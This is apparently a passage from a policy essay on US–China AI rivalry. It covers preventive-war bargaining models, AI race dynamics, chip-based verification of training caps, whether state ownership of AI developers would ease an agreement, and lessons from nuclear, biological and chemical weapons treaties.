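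A deal may also seem impossible because the stake can't be divided. For example, only one state can hold a decisive strategic advantage. Fearon doubts that many disputes are like this, since states can pay each other, take turns or bring in other issues. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that they could draw lots. If A had a 60% chance in the draw, it could expect 60 instead of the 50 it would get from war, and B could expect 40 instead of 30. But the loser would have no reason to accept the result, so the real obstacle is that neither side can trust the other to keep its promise.

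No court or police force can make states keep such promises, and this matters most when attacking first is a big advantage. Suppose A has a 75% chance of winning if it attacks first but only 45% if B attacks first. A then needs at least 65 to refrain from attacking, and B needs at least 45. These add up to 110 again, even though both would prefer peace. No division is stable when the gap between A's two chances (here 30 points) exceeds the combined cost of war (20). AI that could disable an opponent's defences in the first hour might create such a gap. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages rarely cause a war by themselves, but they leave less room for a deal.

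### A state that is about to fall behind

A state that expects to become much stronger can't credibly promise to stay generous afterwards. Even a rival that never expects an attack may attack first, while it still has a good chance of winning, because it fears the terms it would have to accept later.

Powell worked out how large the shift has to be. Let f be the fraction of the stake that a war destroys, and let Δ be the increase in the rising state's chance of winning between one round of bargaining and the next. If both states care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state prefers to attack when

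Δ × (1 − f) > f.

In the first example, the two sides together lose 20% of the stake, so f is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

For example, suppose a war would destroy 20% of the stake, and the rising state's chance of winning one is about to jump from 40% to 80%. After the jump, the rising state could expect to get 64% of the stake by fighting (80% of the surviving 80%), so it would accept no less in a deal, leaving the declining state with at most 36%. If the declining state attacks now, it has a 60% chance of winning the surviving 80%, which is worth 48%. The rising state can offer it the whole stake until the jump, but that is worth little if the jump is only months away.

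The table shows the same reasoning for several invented cases. In each case, a benefit a year from now is worth 95% of the same benefit today, and attacking at the start is worth 48% of the stake to the declining state.

| Rising state's chance of winning | Time the shift takes | Most the declining state could get in peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 6 months | 61% | A deal is possible |
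| 40% to 80% | 6 months | 38% | Attack |
| 40% to 80% | 2 years, at a steady pace | 42% | Attack |
| 40% to 80% | 8 years, at a steady pace | 58% | A deal is possible |

In the third case, power shifts by less than two points each month, yet the declining state still attacks because it expects to lose 40 points in total, and two good years don't make up for a permanently poor share. With these numbers, the shift would have to take a little over four years for a deal to be possible. If the states valued the future more highly, at 99% a year, it would have to take more than 20 years. Krainin (2015) likewise found that fairly slow shifts can cause a preventive war if they persist.

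A long takeoff may not be enough to make states bargain. If power stayed the same for almost eight years and then jumped by 40 points, the declining state would attack just before the jump. AI could easily cause such a jump if progress suddenly sped up. A gradual takeoff therefore favours bargaining only if each step is small relative to what the states would lose by fighting, and the steps don't add up to a large shift within a few years.

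Powell's threshold is also the generous one, because in his example the declining state makes the offers. In Fearon's version the rising state dictates terms, and it will later offer its rival no more than the rival could get from a war. The declining state then attacks if

δ × p₂ − p₁ > c × (1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances now and next year, δ is the weight that states give to next year compared with this one, and c is the war's cost to the declining state, measured in years of the stake's value. If δ is 0.95, the whole stake is worth 20 years of benefits, and a war that costs a tenth of it has a c of 2. An increase from 40% to 43% is then enough. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could certainly dictate terms, so Fearon's version may be closer to the truth about superintelligence.

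But states have more reason to bargain when war would be very destructive. If a war would destroy half of the stake, Powell's threshold is 100 points, which no shift can exceed. Nuclear weapons therefore make open war over AI much less attractive. If an attack would destroy only 2% of the stake, the threshold is about two points. This helps explain the appeal of covert sabotage, although sabotage usually delays a rival without settling the dispute for good.

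Nobody knows how much a lead in AI would affect a state's chance of winning a war, so the numbers can't predict what China or the United States would do. They do show that a government would want to know how much power is about to shift, how fast, and how much the states would lose by fighting.

### Could states bargain over power itself?

A rising state could avoid a preventive attack by giving up some of its future strength. *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011) argues that shifts in power never lead to war if two states can negotiate over the sources of their power as well as over what they are disputing. If the rising state limits its weapons now, its rival doesn't have to trust it later, because it won't have the means to demand much more. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's rebuilt navy at about two-thirds the size of Britain's so that Britain would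 not feel compelled to attack.

Compute is the obvious source of power to limit in AI. If a cap on training kept the rising state's chance at 60% instead of 80%, the shift over six months would be 20 points. The declining state could then get up to 53% of the stake peacefully, more than the 48% it expects from attacking.

Chadefaux also describes when this fails. States can't give up knowledge or experience the way they can scrap ships. Chadefaux answers that knowledge mostly adds to the value of material strength and does little without it. That is partly true of AI, since even the best training method needs chips, but a much better method may need far fewer of them. Some sources of power also can't be limited by degrees. Chadefaux's example is a state's first nuclear weapon, and the first AI that can fully replace human AI researchers might be another. Finally, the same resource can serve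 both prosperity and war. China might refuse to slow its economic growth just to reassure its neighbours, and data centres also have both economic and military uses.

States that don't reach a deal have to keep paying for their own protection. Powell recounts that in 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about his worry that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. An AI race with no end in sight might put similar pressure on a government, and a cap on both sides would relieve it.

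### Does knowing more about a rival make AI safer?

Fearon's model suggests that rivals should learn as much as possible about each other's strength. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about a race to build AI.

In their model, each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and otherwise causes a disaster. A disaster is worth 0 to every team, a team's own success is worth 1, and a rival's success is worth 1 minus the team's "enmity". If its enmity is 1, a team therefore considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

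The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams when capability can range from 0 to 1.5, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas.

| What the teams know | Full enmity | Half enmity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability, including their own | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 30% |

If each team knows only its own capability, a weak team knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions when a rival is close behind. If teams know nothing about capability, including their own, a team can't tell whether slightly less safety would change the result, but it would certainly face more danger if it won. In the model, this ignorance is always safest. Either of the other two cases can be the more dangerous one, and full openness is safer than private knowledge when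 enmity is low and capability matters little.

More competitors usually make things worse. With five teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster is 70% even if nobody knows anything.

The model has a single finish line and one winner, which suits a sudden takeoff better than a gradual one. It also assumes that every team dislikes every other team equally and that any precaution slows a team down. But some safety work, such as making an AI system follow instructions reliably, makes the system more useful. And developers are no longer completely ignorant of their own and one another's capabilities, because they measure their own progress and test one another's products.

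The teams in the model learn about capability but never make agreements about safety, which is the most important omission for a treaty. Armstrong and colleagues accept that better coordination could let teams agree to take more precautions than they would in a race, and that secrecy might make this harder. A government has less reason to cut corners if it knows its rival is keeping to an agreed limit, but may have more if it learns its rival is three weeks behind. Inspectors should therefore be able to confirm that a state is keeping to the limits without revealing how good its models are.

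### How could states check compliance?

Most proposals for verification start with chips, because states can count them. Belfield suggests registering every advanced chip under a unique identity, tracking who owns it, and checking a random sample. If a country diverted 1% of its registered chips to a secret project, inspectors who tried to locate 300 registered chips at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one missing. If it diverted only 0.1%, they would need to look for about 3,000 to have the same chance. Inspectors could manage either sample, even in a country with millions of chips.

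A second set of checks covers what the registered chips are doing. Belfield proposes anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres, which inspectors could compare with what they find on site. An auditor could also send cryptographic puzzles to random chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be running an unreported training job. The auditor learns nothing else about the chip's work.

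Chips could also help verify their own location. No signal travels faster than light, so if a chip answers a message from a trusted server within a thousandth of a second, it must be within 150 kilometres of that server. But this shows only where the chip is, and its owner might tamper with it. A government may also not trust security features that its rival designed, as China's complaint about Nvidia's H20 suggests.

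Each method misses something different:

| Method | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Registered chips that go missing | Smuggled chips, and those made before the registry or in secret |
| Data-centre inspection | Tampering, and use that doesn't match the reports | Sites that nobody declared |
| Satellites and power records | Large buildings, cooling equipment and electricity use | Small sites, and what the chips are computing |
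| On-chip mechanisms | A chip's location, and perhaps the size of a training run | Older chips and ones that someone has altered |
| Whistleblowers | Secret sites, new methods and plans to cheat | Projects with few staff, or whose staff are too frightened to talk |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) reviews many of these options. It concludes that states could eventually rely on six largely independent approaches, which use security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. If one approach failed, another might still catch a violation. But engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the technology, and the review covers only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips.

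### Small sites and better algorithms

Large sites are easy to find. An H100 chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as the homes in a medium-sized city. A satellite can photograph the building, its cooling equipment and its power lines. Belfield thought in 2024 that a leading training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts, which would be even harder to hide.

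A site with 1,000 chips uses about 1.4 megawatts, less than many ordinary factories. It would take almost ten months to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold in the proposed American ban, but such a site becomes more threatening as algorithms improve. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, the compute needed would halve six times, and the same site could match the result of the ten-month run in four and a half days.

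A treaty could lower its threshold every year to keep up, but inspectors would then have to watch many more sites, including universities and ordinary businesses. They would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving, and the best methods might be secret. A state could also train one model across a hundred small sites, though slow connections between them make this inefficient today. Belfield acknowledges that large improvements in algorithms or distributed training would weaken the case for governing AI through compute. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* similarly warns that rivals can probably see each other's projects now only because frontier training needs many thousands of chips.

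Algorithmic research inside a declared data centre is even harder to detect. Inspectors might confirm that a developer had kept every training run below the limit while its automated researchers discovered a method that made the limit meaningless. Limiting experiments as well as large training runs would help, but checking compliance would require detailed records of what the chips had done. The best source of information is probably the staff who work with a new method, because they know how much better it is. But fewer people will have this knowledge as AI takes over more of the research.

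### How quickly would inspectors have to find a violation?

Verification only has to catch serious violations, and catch them before the cheater gains so much power that the other side would have done better to attack. Suppose a secret project adds five percentage points a month to the cheater's chance of winning a war, and that point comes at a gain of 25 points. The other state then has five months to discover the project and respond. If inspectors need three months to find it and the government needs one to respond, the agreement can survive an attempt to cheat. If AI progress is twice as fast, the state has only two and a half months, and the same inspectors would find the project too late.

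States could gain more time by setting the limit well below the dangerous level, so that a cheater would take longer to reach that level. But they would then give up more of the benefits of AI, and each would have more to gain from cheating while the other complied. They could also keep most advanced chips in a few declared places, so that a large secret cluster would take longer to assemble.

Belfield thought that building the international institutions for an agreement could take years or decades. If the strongest AI arrives within a year or two, the first agreement would have to rely mostly on what already exists: sales records, satellite images, electricity meters, spies, and inspectors both governments are willing to let in.

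## Would state ownership make a US–China agreement easier?

A deal between the United States and China might be easier if the two states owned their leading AI developers. A government can invite foreign inspectors into a data centre it owns, but it needs a law, a contract or the owner's consent to let them into a private one. However, state ownership would silence many of the people who now make cheating hard to hide, and states have a mixed record of limiting weapons programmes they ran themselves.

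### The case for ownership

State ownership would reduce the number of parties to an agreement. Five American developers signed the September accord, and Anthropic's report of the same month named seven Chinese ones. Suppose all twelve agreed to limit their training runs, and each had a 95% chance of complying in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all twelve complied that year would be 0.95¹², or about 54%. For two state projects under the same assumptions, it would be about 90%. But a violation by a state project would be more serious, because a company has only its own chips and a state project might have most of the country's.

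If a state owns its AI developers, its negotiators can commit them to an agreement. It was unclear whether American negotiators could do this in 2026. According to a transcript in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that "everything has been voluntary by the companies". The export controls the US government used a month later don't cover training inside the United States, and companies can challenge them in court. If both governments agreed to cap training runs and an American judge struck down the order enforcing the cap, China would have complied with an agreement that Washington could not enforce on its own companies.

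Commercial pressure to keep training would probably fall too. A private developer that stops training for a year still has to pay for its data centres and reassure its investors. A state project with no customers could pause more easily if its leaders wanted to.

Finally, inspectors would need fewer permissions under state ownership. As the owner, the state could hand over electricity records, open the server rooms and tell staff to answer questions. In the United States, officials generally need consent or a warrant to search a private business.

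### The case against ownership

Foreign governments can learn a lot about private developers without inspecting them. They can buy access to a released model and test it, and they can read the prospectus of a company that wants to sell shares. They also learn from staff. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure from employees who worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely. A state project would have no outside investors to inform and might never release a model. It would also probably be classified, so an employee who spoke to a journalist could go to prison.

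A state that owned the best AI would probably use it for military work, and would then have more to hide from inspectors. The United States, for example, lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect its civilian nuclear sites but excludes those with direct national-security significance. If the same data centre were used to train civilian models and plan cyberattacks, the government might well exclude the whole building.

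National prestige could make a state project harder to stop. When Fox News asked President Trump in May about guardrails for AI, he said they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". He already saw private companies' work as a national contest. A president who had founded a national project would find it even harder to justify pausing it while China's continued.

### Negotiating abroad and at home

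In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators bargain with one another. At the second, each has to win acceptance for the deal at home, either through a formal vote or from the people whose cooperation it needs. Putnam called the set of deals that a country would accept domestically its "win-set". Two countries can agree only if their win-sets overlap.

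Suppose a treaty would divide a fixed amount of compute for frontier training between the United States and China. The figures in this table are invented.

| Opposition at home | Smallest US share that Washington can accept | Largest US share that Beijing can accept | Possible US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in both countries | 55% | 65% | 55–65% |
| Moderate in the US | 63% | 65% | 63–65% |
| Strong in the US | 70% | 65% | No deal |
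| Moderate in both countries | 63% | 60% | No deal |

In the second case, the American negotiator can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything below 63%, and so gets a better deal than one whose Senate would accept less. With slightly more opposition, no deal is possible. The last case is perhaps the most worrying, because moderate opposition in either country alone would have helped that country's negotiator, but opposition in both makes agreement impossible.

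Both governments have such opponents. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society argues that the two countries will not reach a lasting détente unless both presidents restrain hardliners at home. Ma (2026), in *Trump and Xi Are Angling for Three Years of Stability*, similarly thinks that each leader's political strength at home will limit the effectiveness of deals the two make directly. President Trump's party has since lost control of Congress. A formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 of the 100 senators can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed three years earlier.

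If the US government owned the AI companies, they could no longer lobby against a treaty as private firms. This would enlarge the American win-set, the range of agreements that could win approval at home. But Putnam observed that a government free of domestic pressure is also easier to pressure abroad. American negotiators could no longer resist a Chinese demand by saying that the companies would refuse to comply.

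Government organisations can oppose treaties too. In 1963 Edward Teller, who had helped found the government's weapons laboratory at Livermore, testified against a partial ban on nuclear tests. Military leaders supported the ban on condition that underground testing continued. A state AI laboratory would have its own experts, budget and allies in Congress, and might resist a cap as hard as a company would.

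Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks its word on purpose, from involuntary defection, in which it can't deliver what it promised because somebody at home refuses. State ownership makes involuntary defection less likely because the government can give the developer orders, but it makes voluntary defection easier because fewer people outside the government would know about it.

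### Four combinations of owners

The effects depend on who owns the developers in each country.

| Developers | Who can promise | Who can check | Who can cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private in both countries | Each government, if its law covers every developer | Inspectors, spies, domestic regulators, investors, customers and staff | A company, or a government with a secret project |
| State-owned in both | Each government, directly | Inspectors and spies | Either state, with most of its country's compute |
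| State-owned in the US, private in China | The US directly; China through orders to its companies | China has inspectors and spies; the US can also test Chinese models | The US government, or a Chinese company with or without official help |
| Private in the US, state-owned in China | China directly; the US through a law | The US has inspectors and spies; China can also learn from American investors, staff and courts | The Chinese government, or an American company |

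Private ownership in both countries is close to the situation in 2026, except that neither country has a law that caps training. Its main advantage is that a company that violates the cap usually has to deceive its own government as well as the foreign one. If foreign inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering a violation and domestic regulators have an independent 60% chance, the company escapes both only 20% of the time. A state that breaks its promise has to escape only the foreign inspectors, which it would do 50% of the time.

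Private ownership is a weaker safeguard against cheating in China than in the United States. Chinese officials could help a private developer cheat, and no independent court or newspaper would be likely to expose them. An American government could try the same thing, but it would have to trust thousands of employees who can resign, sue or talk to Congress.

A US–China agreement would have the clearest promises but the weakest checks if each state owned its AI developer. It would then depend almost entirely on inspectors, so it could fail under weak inspections that an agreement covering private developers might survive.

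Mixed cases, in which only one state owns its developers, are awkward because that state can see much more of the other's progress. If American developers stayed private while China merged its own into a state project, Chinese officials could follow American progress in the news, while American officials would depend on inspections and spies. Senators would then have an obvious reason to vote against the treaty. China would have the same complaint if the positions were reversed, especially since its developers publish many of their model weights. Negotiators could correct the imbalance by giving inspectors more access to the state project, but the state that had just taken over its developers would probably be less willing to agree than the other.

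### What three weapons treaties suggest

Nuclear arms control is the clearest case of negotiation between two state programmes. Moscow and Washington each controlled all the bombs in their country from the start, and no company could overrule them. Even so, they did not agree to a partial test ban until 1963, 14 years after the first Soviet test, or to the first limits on long-range missiles until 1972. They did not accept regular inspections on each other's territory until the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

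Inspections were the main obstacle to a complete nuclear test ban. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that by early 1963 the two sides differed over the number of inspections a year. The Americans wanted seven, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three. The two governments then dropped underground tests from the ban, because outsiders could confuse them with earthquakes, and agreed on the rest in less than two weeks. Khrushchev's government owned every site the inspectors might have visited, so it could have let them in, but it regarded them as spies.

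The 1987 treaty also shows that a state can offer access to a plant it doesn't run. American inspectors kept watch outside a Soviet state missile factory at Votkinsk, while Soviet inspectors did the same outside a rocket-motor plant in Utah run by a private company, Hercules.

The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a state can hide a large violation of an arms treaty. The convention opened for signature in 1972 and banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug enterprise. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned how large the programme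 was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

A large staff usually protects against cheating, because somebody talks. That protection failed here because the state employed everyone involved and could punish them. The case doesn't isolate the effect of ownership, since a private company might also have cheated under a treaty without inspections. Private industry also made it harder to add inspections later. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, partly to protect the trade secrets of American drug and biotechnology companies.

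Chemical companies were much more helpful. Negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, had to cover thousands of private plants that made pesticides and plastics from ingredients that could also be used in weapons. Companies advised them on how to check a plant without exposing its trade secrets, and opened some of their own plants for trial inspections. The American industry then lobbied the Senate to approve the treaty. It had a commercial reason, because the treaty restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that stayed out. The industry estimated that it could lose $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. The Senate approved the treaty in 1997 by 74 votes to 26.

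Private ownership did delay inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the United States ratified the treaty, Congress took 18 months to pass the law that let inspectors into private plants, and inspections of American commercial plants began only in 2000. But the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles in 2023. States have committed the best-known violations since the treaty took effect. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined, and Britain blamed Russia for a nerve-agent attack in Salisbury in 2018.

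Three treaties are too few to prove much, and they differ in more than ownership. By 1993 the Cold War was over and the great powers no longer cared much about chemical weapons, while the United States and China both care a great deal about AI. Still, the treaties fit poorly with the idea that state ownership is the key to agreement. Two state programmes took decades to accept inspections, another state programme cheated on a huge scale, and a private industry with something to gain helped make inspections work.

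### Where the US–China talks stand

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 but reached no concrete agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The subject then received little attention until Anthropic announced Mythos.

Trump and Xi discussed AI at the Beijing summit in mid-May 2026 but signed nothing on it, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On May 19 the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the leaders had agreed to start a dialogue between their governments. Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals.

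China had its own reasons for interest. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes in the DigiChina forum that Chinese officials first suspected Mythos was American hype, but later began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking systems and deny them to China, leaving Chinese networks exposed. Triolo suggests that Washington consider helping China use such models for defence. According to the Cairo Review, any such offer would be politically impossible in Washington, which is an example of the domestic constraint in Putnam's two-level game.

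Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a little more. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the AI channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese list still called it AI.

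On November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, on the day the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect. Their governments gave different accounts of the meeting:

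- Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he also described a narrower rule, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved.
- The Chinese account, in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, quotes Xi as calling for AI to remain under human control. It doesn't mention a military agreement.
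- Trump said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, as Thorbecke reports, but gave no details. At the wider summit the same day, he opposed global regulation of AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)).

These accounts can all be true, since the leaders may have privately agreed on something that China chose not to publish. But an unwritten promise is hard to check when accounts of it differ, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the promise would work. The two governments' accounts had already differed after the Beijing summit, when the White House announced shared goals on Iran's and North Korea's nuclear weapons that Chinese statements did not confirm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss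 Arms Control in China*.

Nothing announced so far limits training or provides for chip counts or inspections. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December in Miami. Agreeing on which incidents each government must report would be a useful next step, and neither government would need to own an AI developer to do this.

### Mistaking control for preparation for war

According to the Cairo Review, the biggest danger as both governments tighten their control is that they will misunderstand each other. Each could mistake the other's safety measures for an attempt to turn AI companies into a weapons programme.

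To Beijing, the evidence that American AI companies work closely with the state looks fairly convincing. The Pentagon punished a company that would not drop its limits on military use, and a former NSA director sits on OpenAI's board. According to the Cairo Review, Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. Company leaders also compare AI to nuclear weapons, and Chinese officials who already believe the companies and the state work closely together may take that comparison as government policy. Many American analysts already regard China's private developers as arms of the state.

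A simple calculation shows where the mistake might lie. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that Washington is preparing to use AI for domination, and they then learn that it has taken over its leading developers. They believe that a government with that aim would do so 90% of the time. If they think a government concerned only with safety would do it 10% of the time, they should now put the chance of hostile intent at

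(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%.

If they think the safety-minded government would do it 60% of the time, the answer is only 27%. The event can be alarming or almost uninformative, depending on how often they think such a government would do the same. Chinese officials have some evidence on this from their own behaviour, because Mythos led them to consider new restrictions on their own developers. They may still judge Americans more harshly than themselves.

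But the suspicion is partly right. American agencies do use these models against China, and a state that takes over a developer for safety reasons can change its aims later. A full takeover would therefore alarm the other side more than a law that applies equally to every developer. Governments could reduce the alarm by publishing the terms of their control, putting a civilian agency in charge and telling the rival in advance. The Cairo Review recommends that the talks cover a few specific subjects, including notice before the release of models with dangerous hacking or biological abilities. Even then, it expects Washington to worry that cooperation will transfer technology to China, and Beijing to worry that safety is an excuse for containment.

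### Does ownership or control matter more?

Control over compute and release matters more than ownership, because a government can have it without buying anything. In the scheme Belfield describes, developers would at first have to notify their government before a frontier training run. Later, they would have to make a detailed case that the run was safe and get the government's approval. A regulator could also block the release of the finished model. An International AI Agency would check that each country enforced such rules, and only countries that passed could import the most advanced chips.

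The IAEA already works in a similar way. Japan promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the agency's inspectors visit reactors that belong to private Japanese power companies. Belfield thinks AI might be easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control.

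Belfield's plan works only if countries want the chips enough to accept the rules, and China may not. In November Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy under licence, while it tried to develop its own. Lee describes a dispute in Beijing between officials who want more computing power and security officials who don't want to depend on American technology. If the security officials win, the United States will have to offer something else, such as matching limits on its own developers.

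Controlling compute is also more useful than controlling model releases, because it applies before a dangerous model exists. State ownership would help most if an agreement had to take effect within weeks, before Congress could act, but buying or seizing the companies would itself take time.

The US government has no clear legal power to stop a training run. The Chinese government could probably stop one at a private developer immediately, but it has no accepted way of proving to Americans that it has done so.
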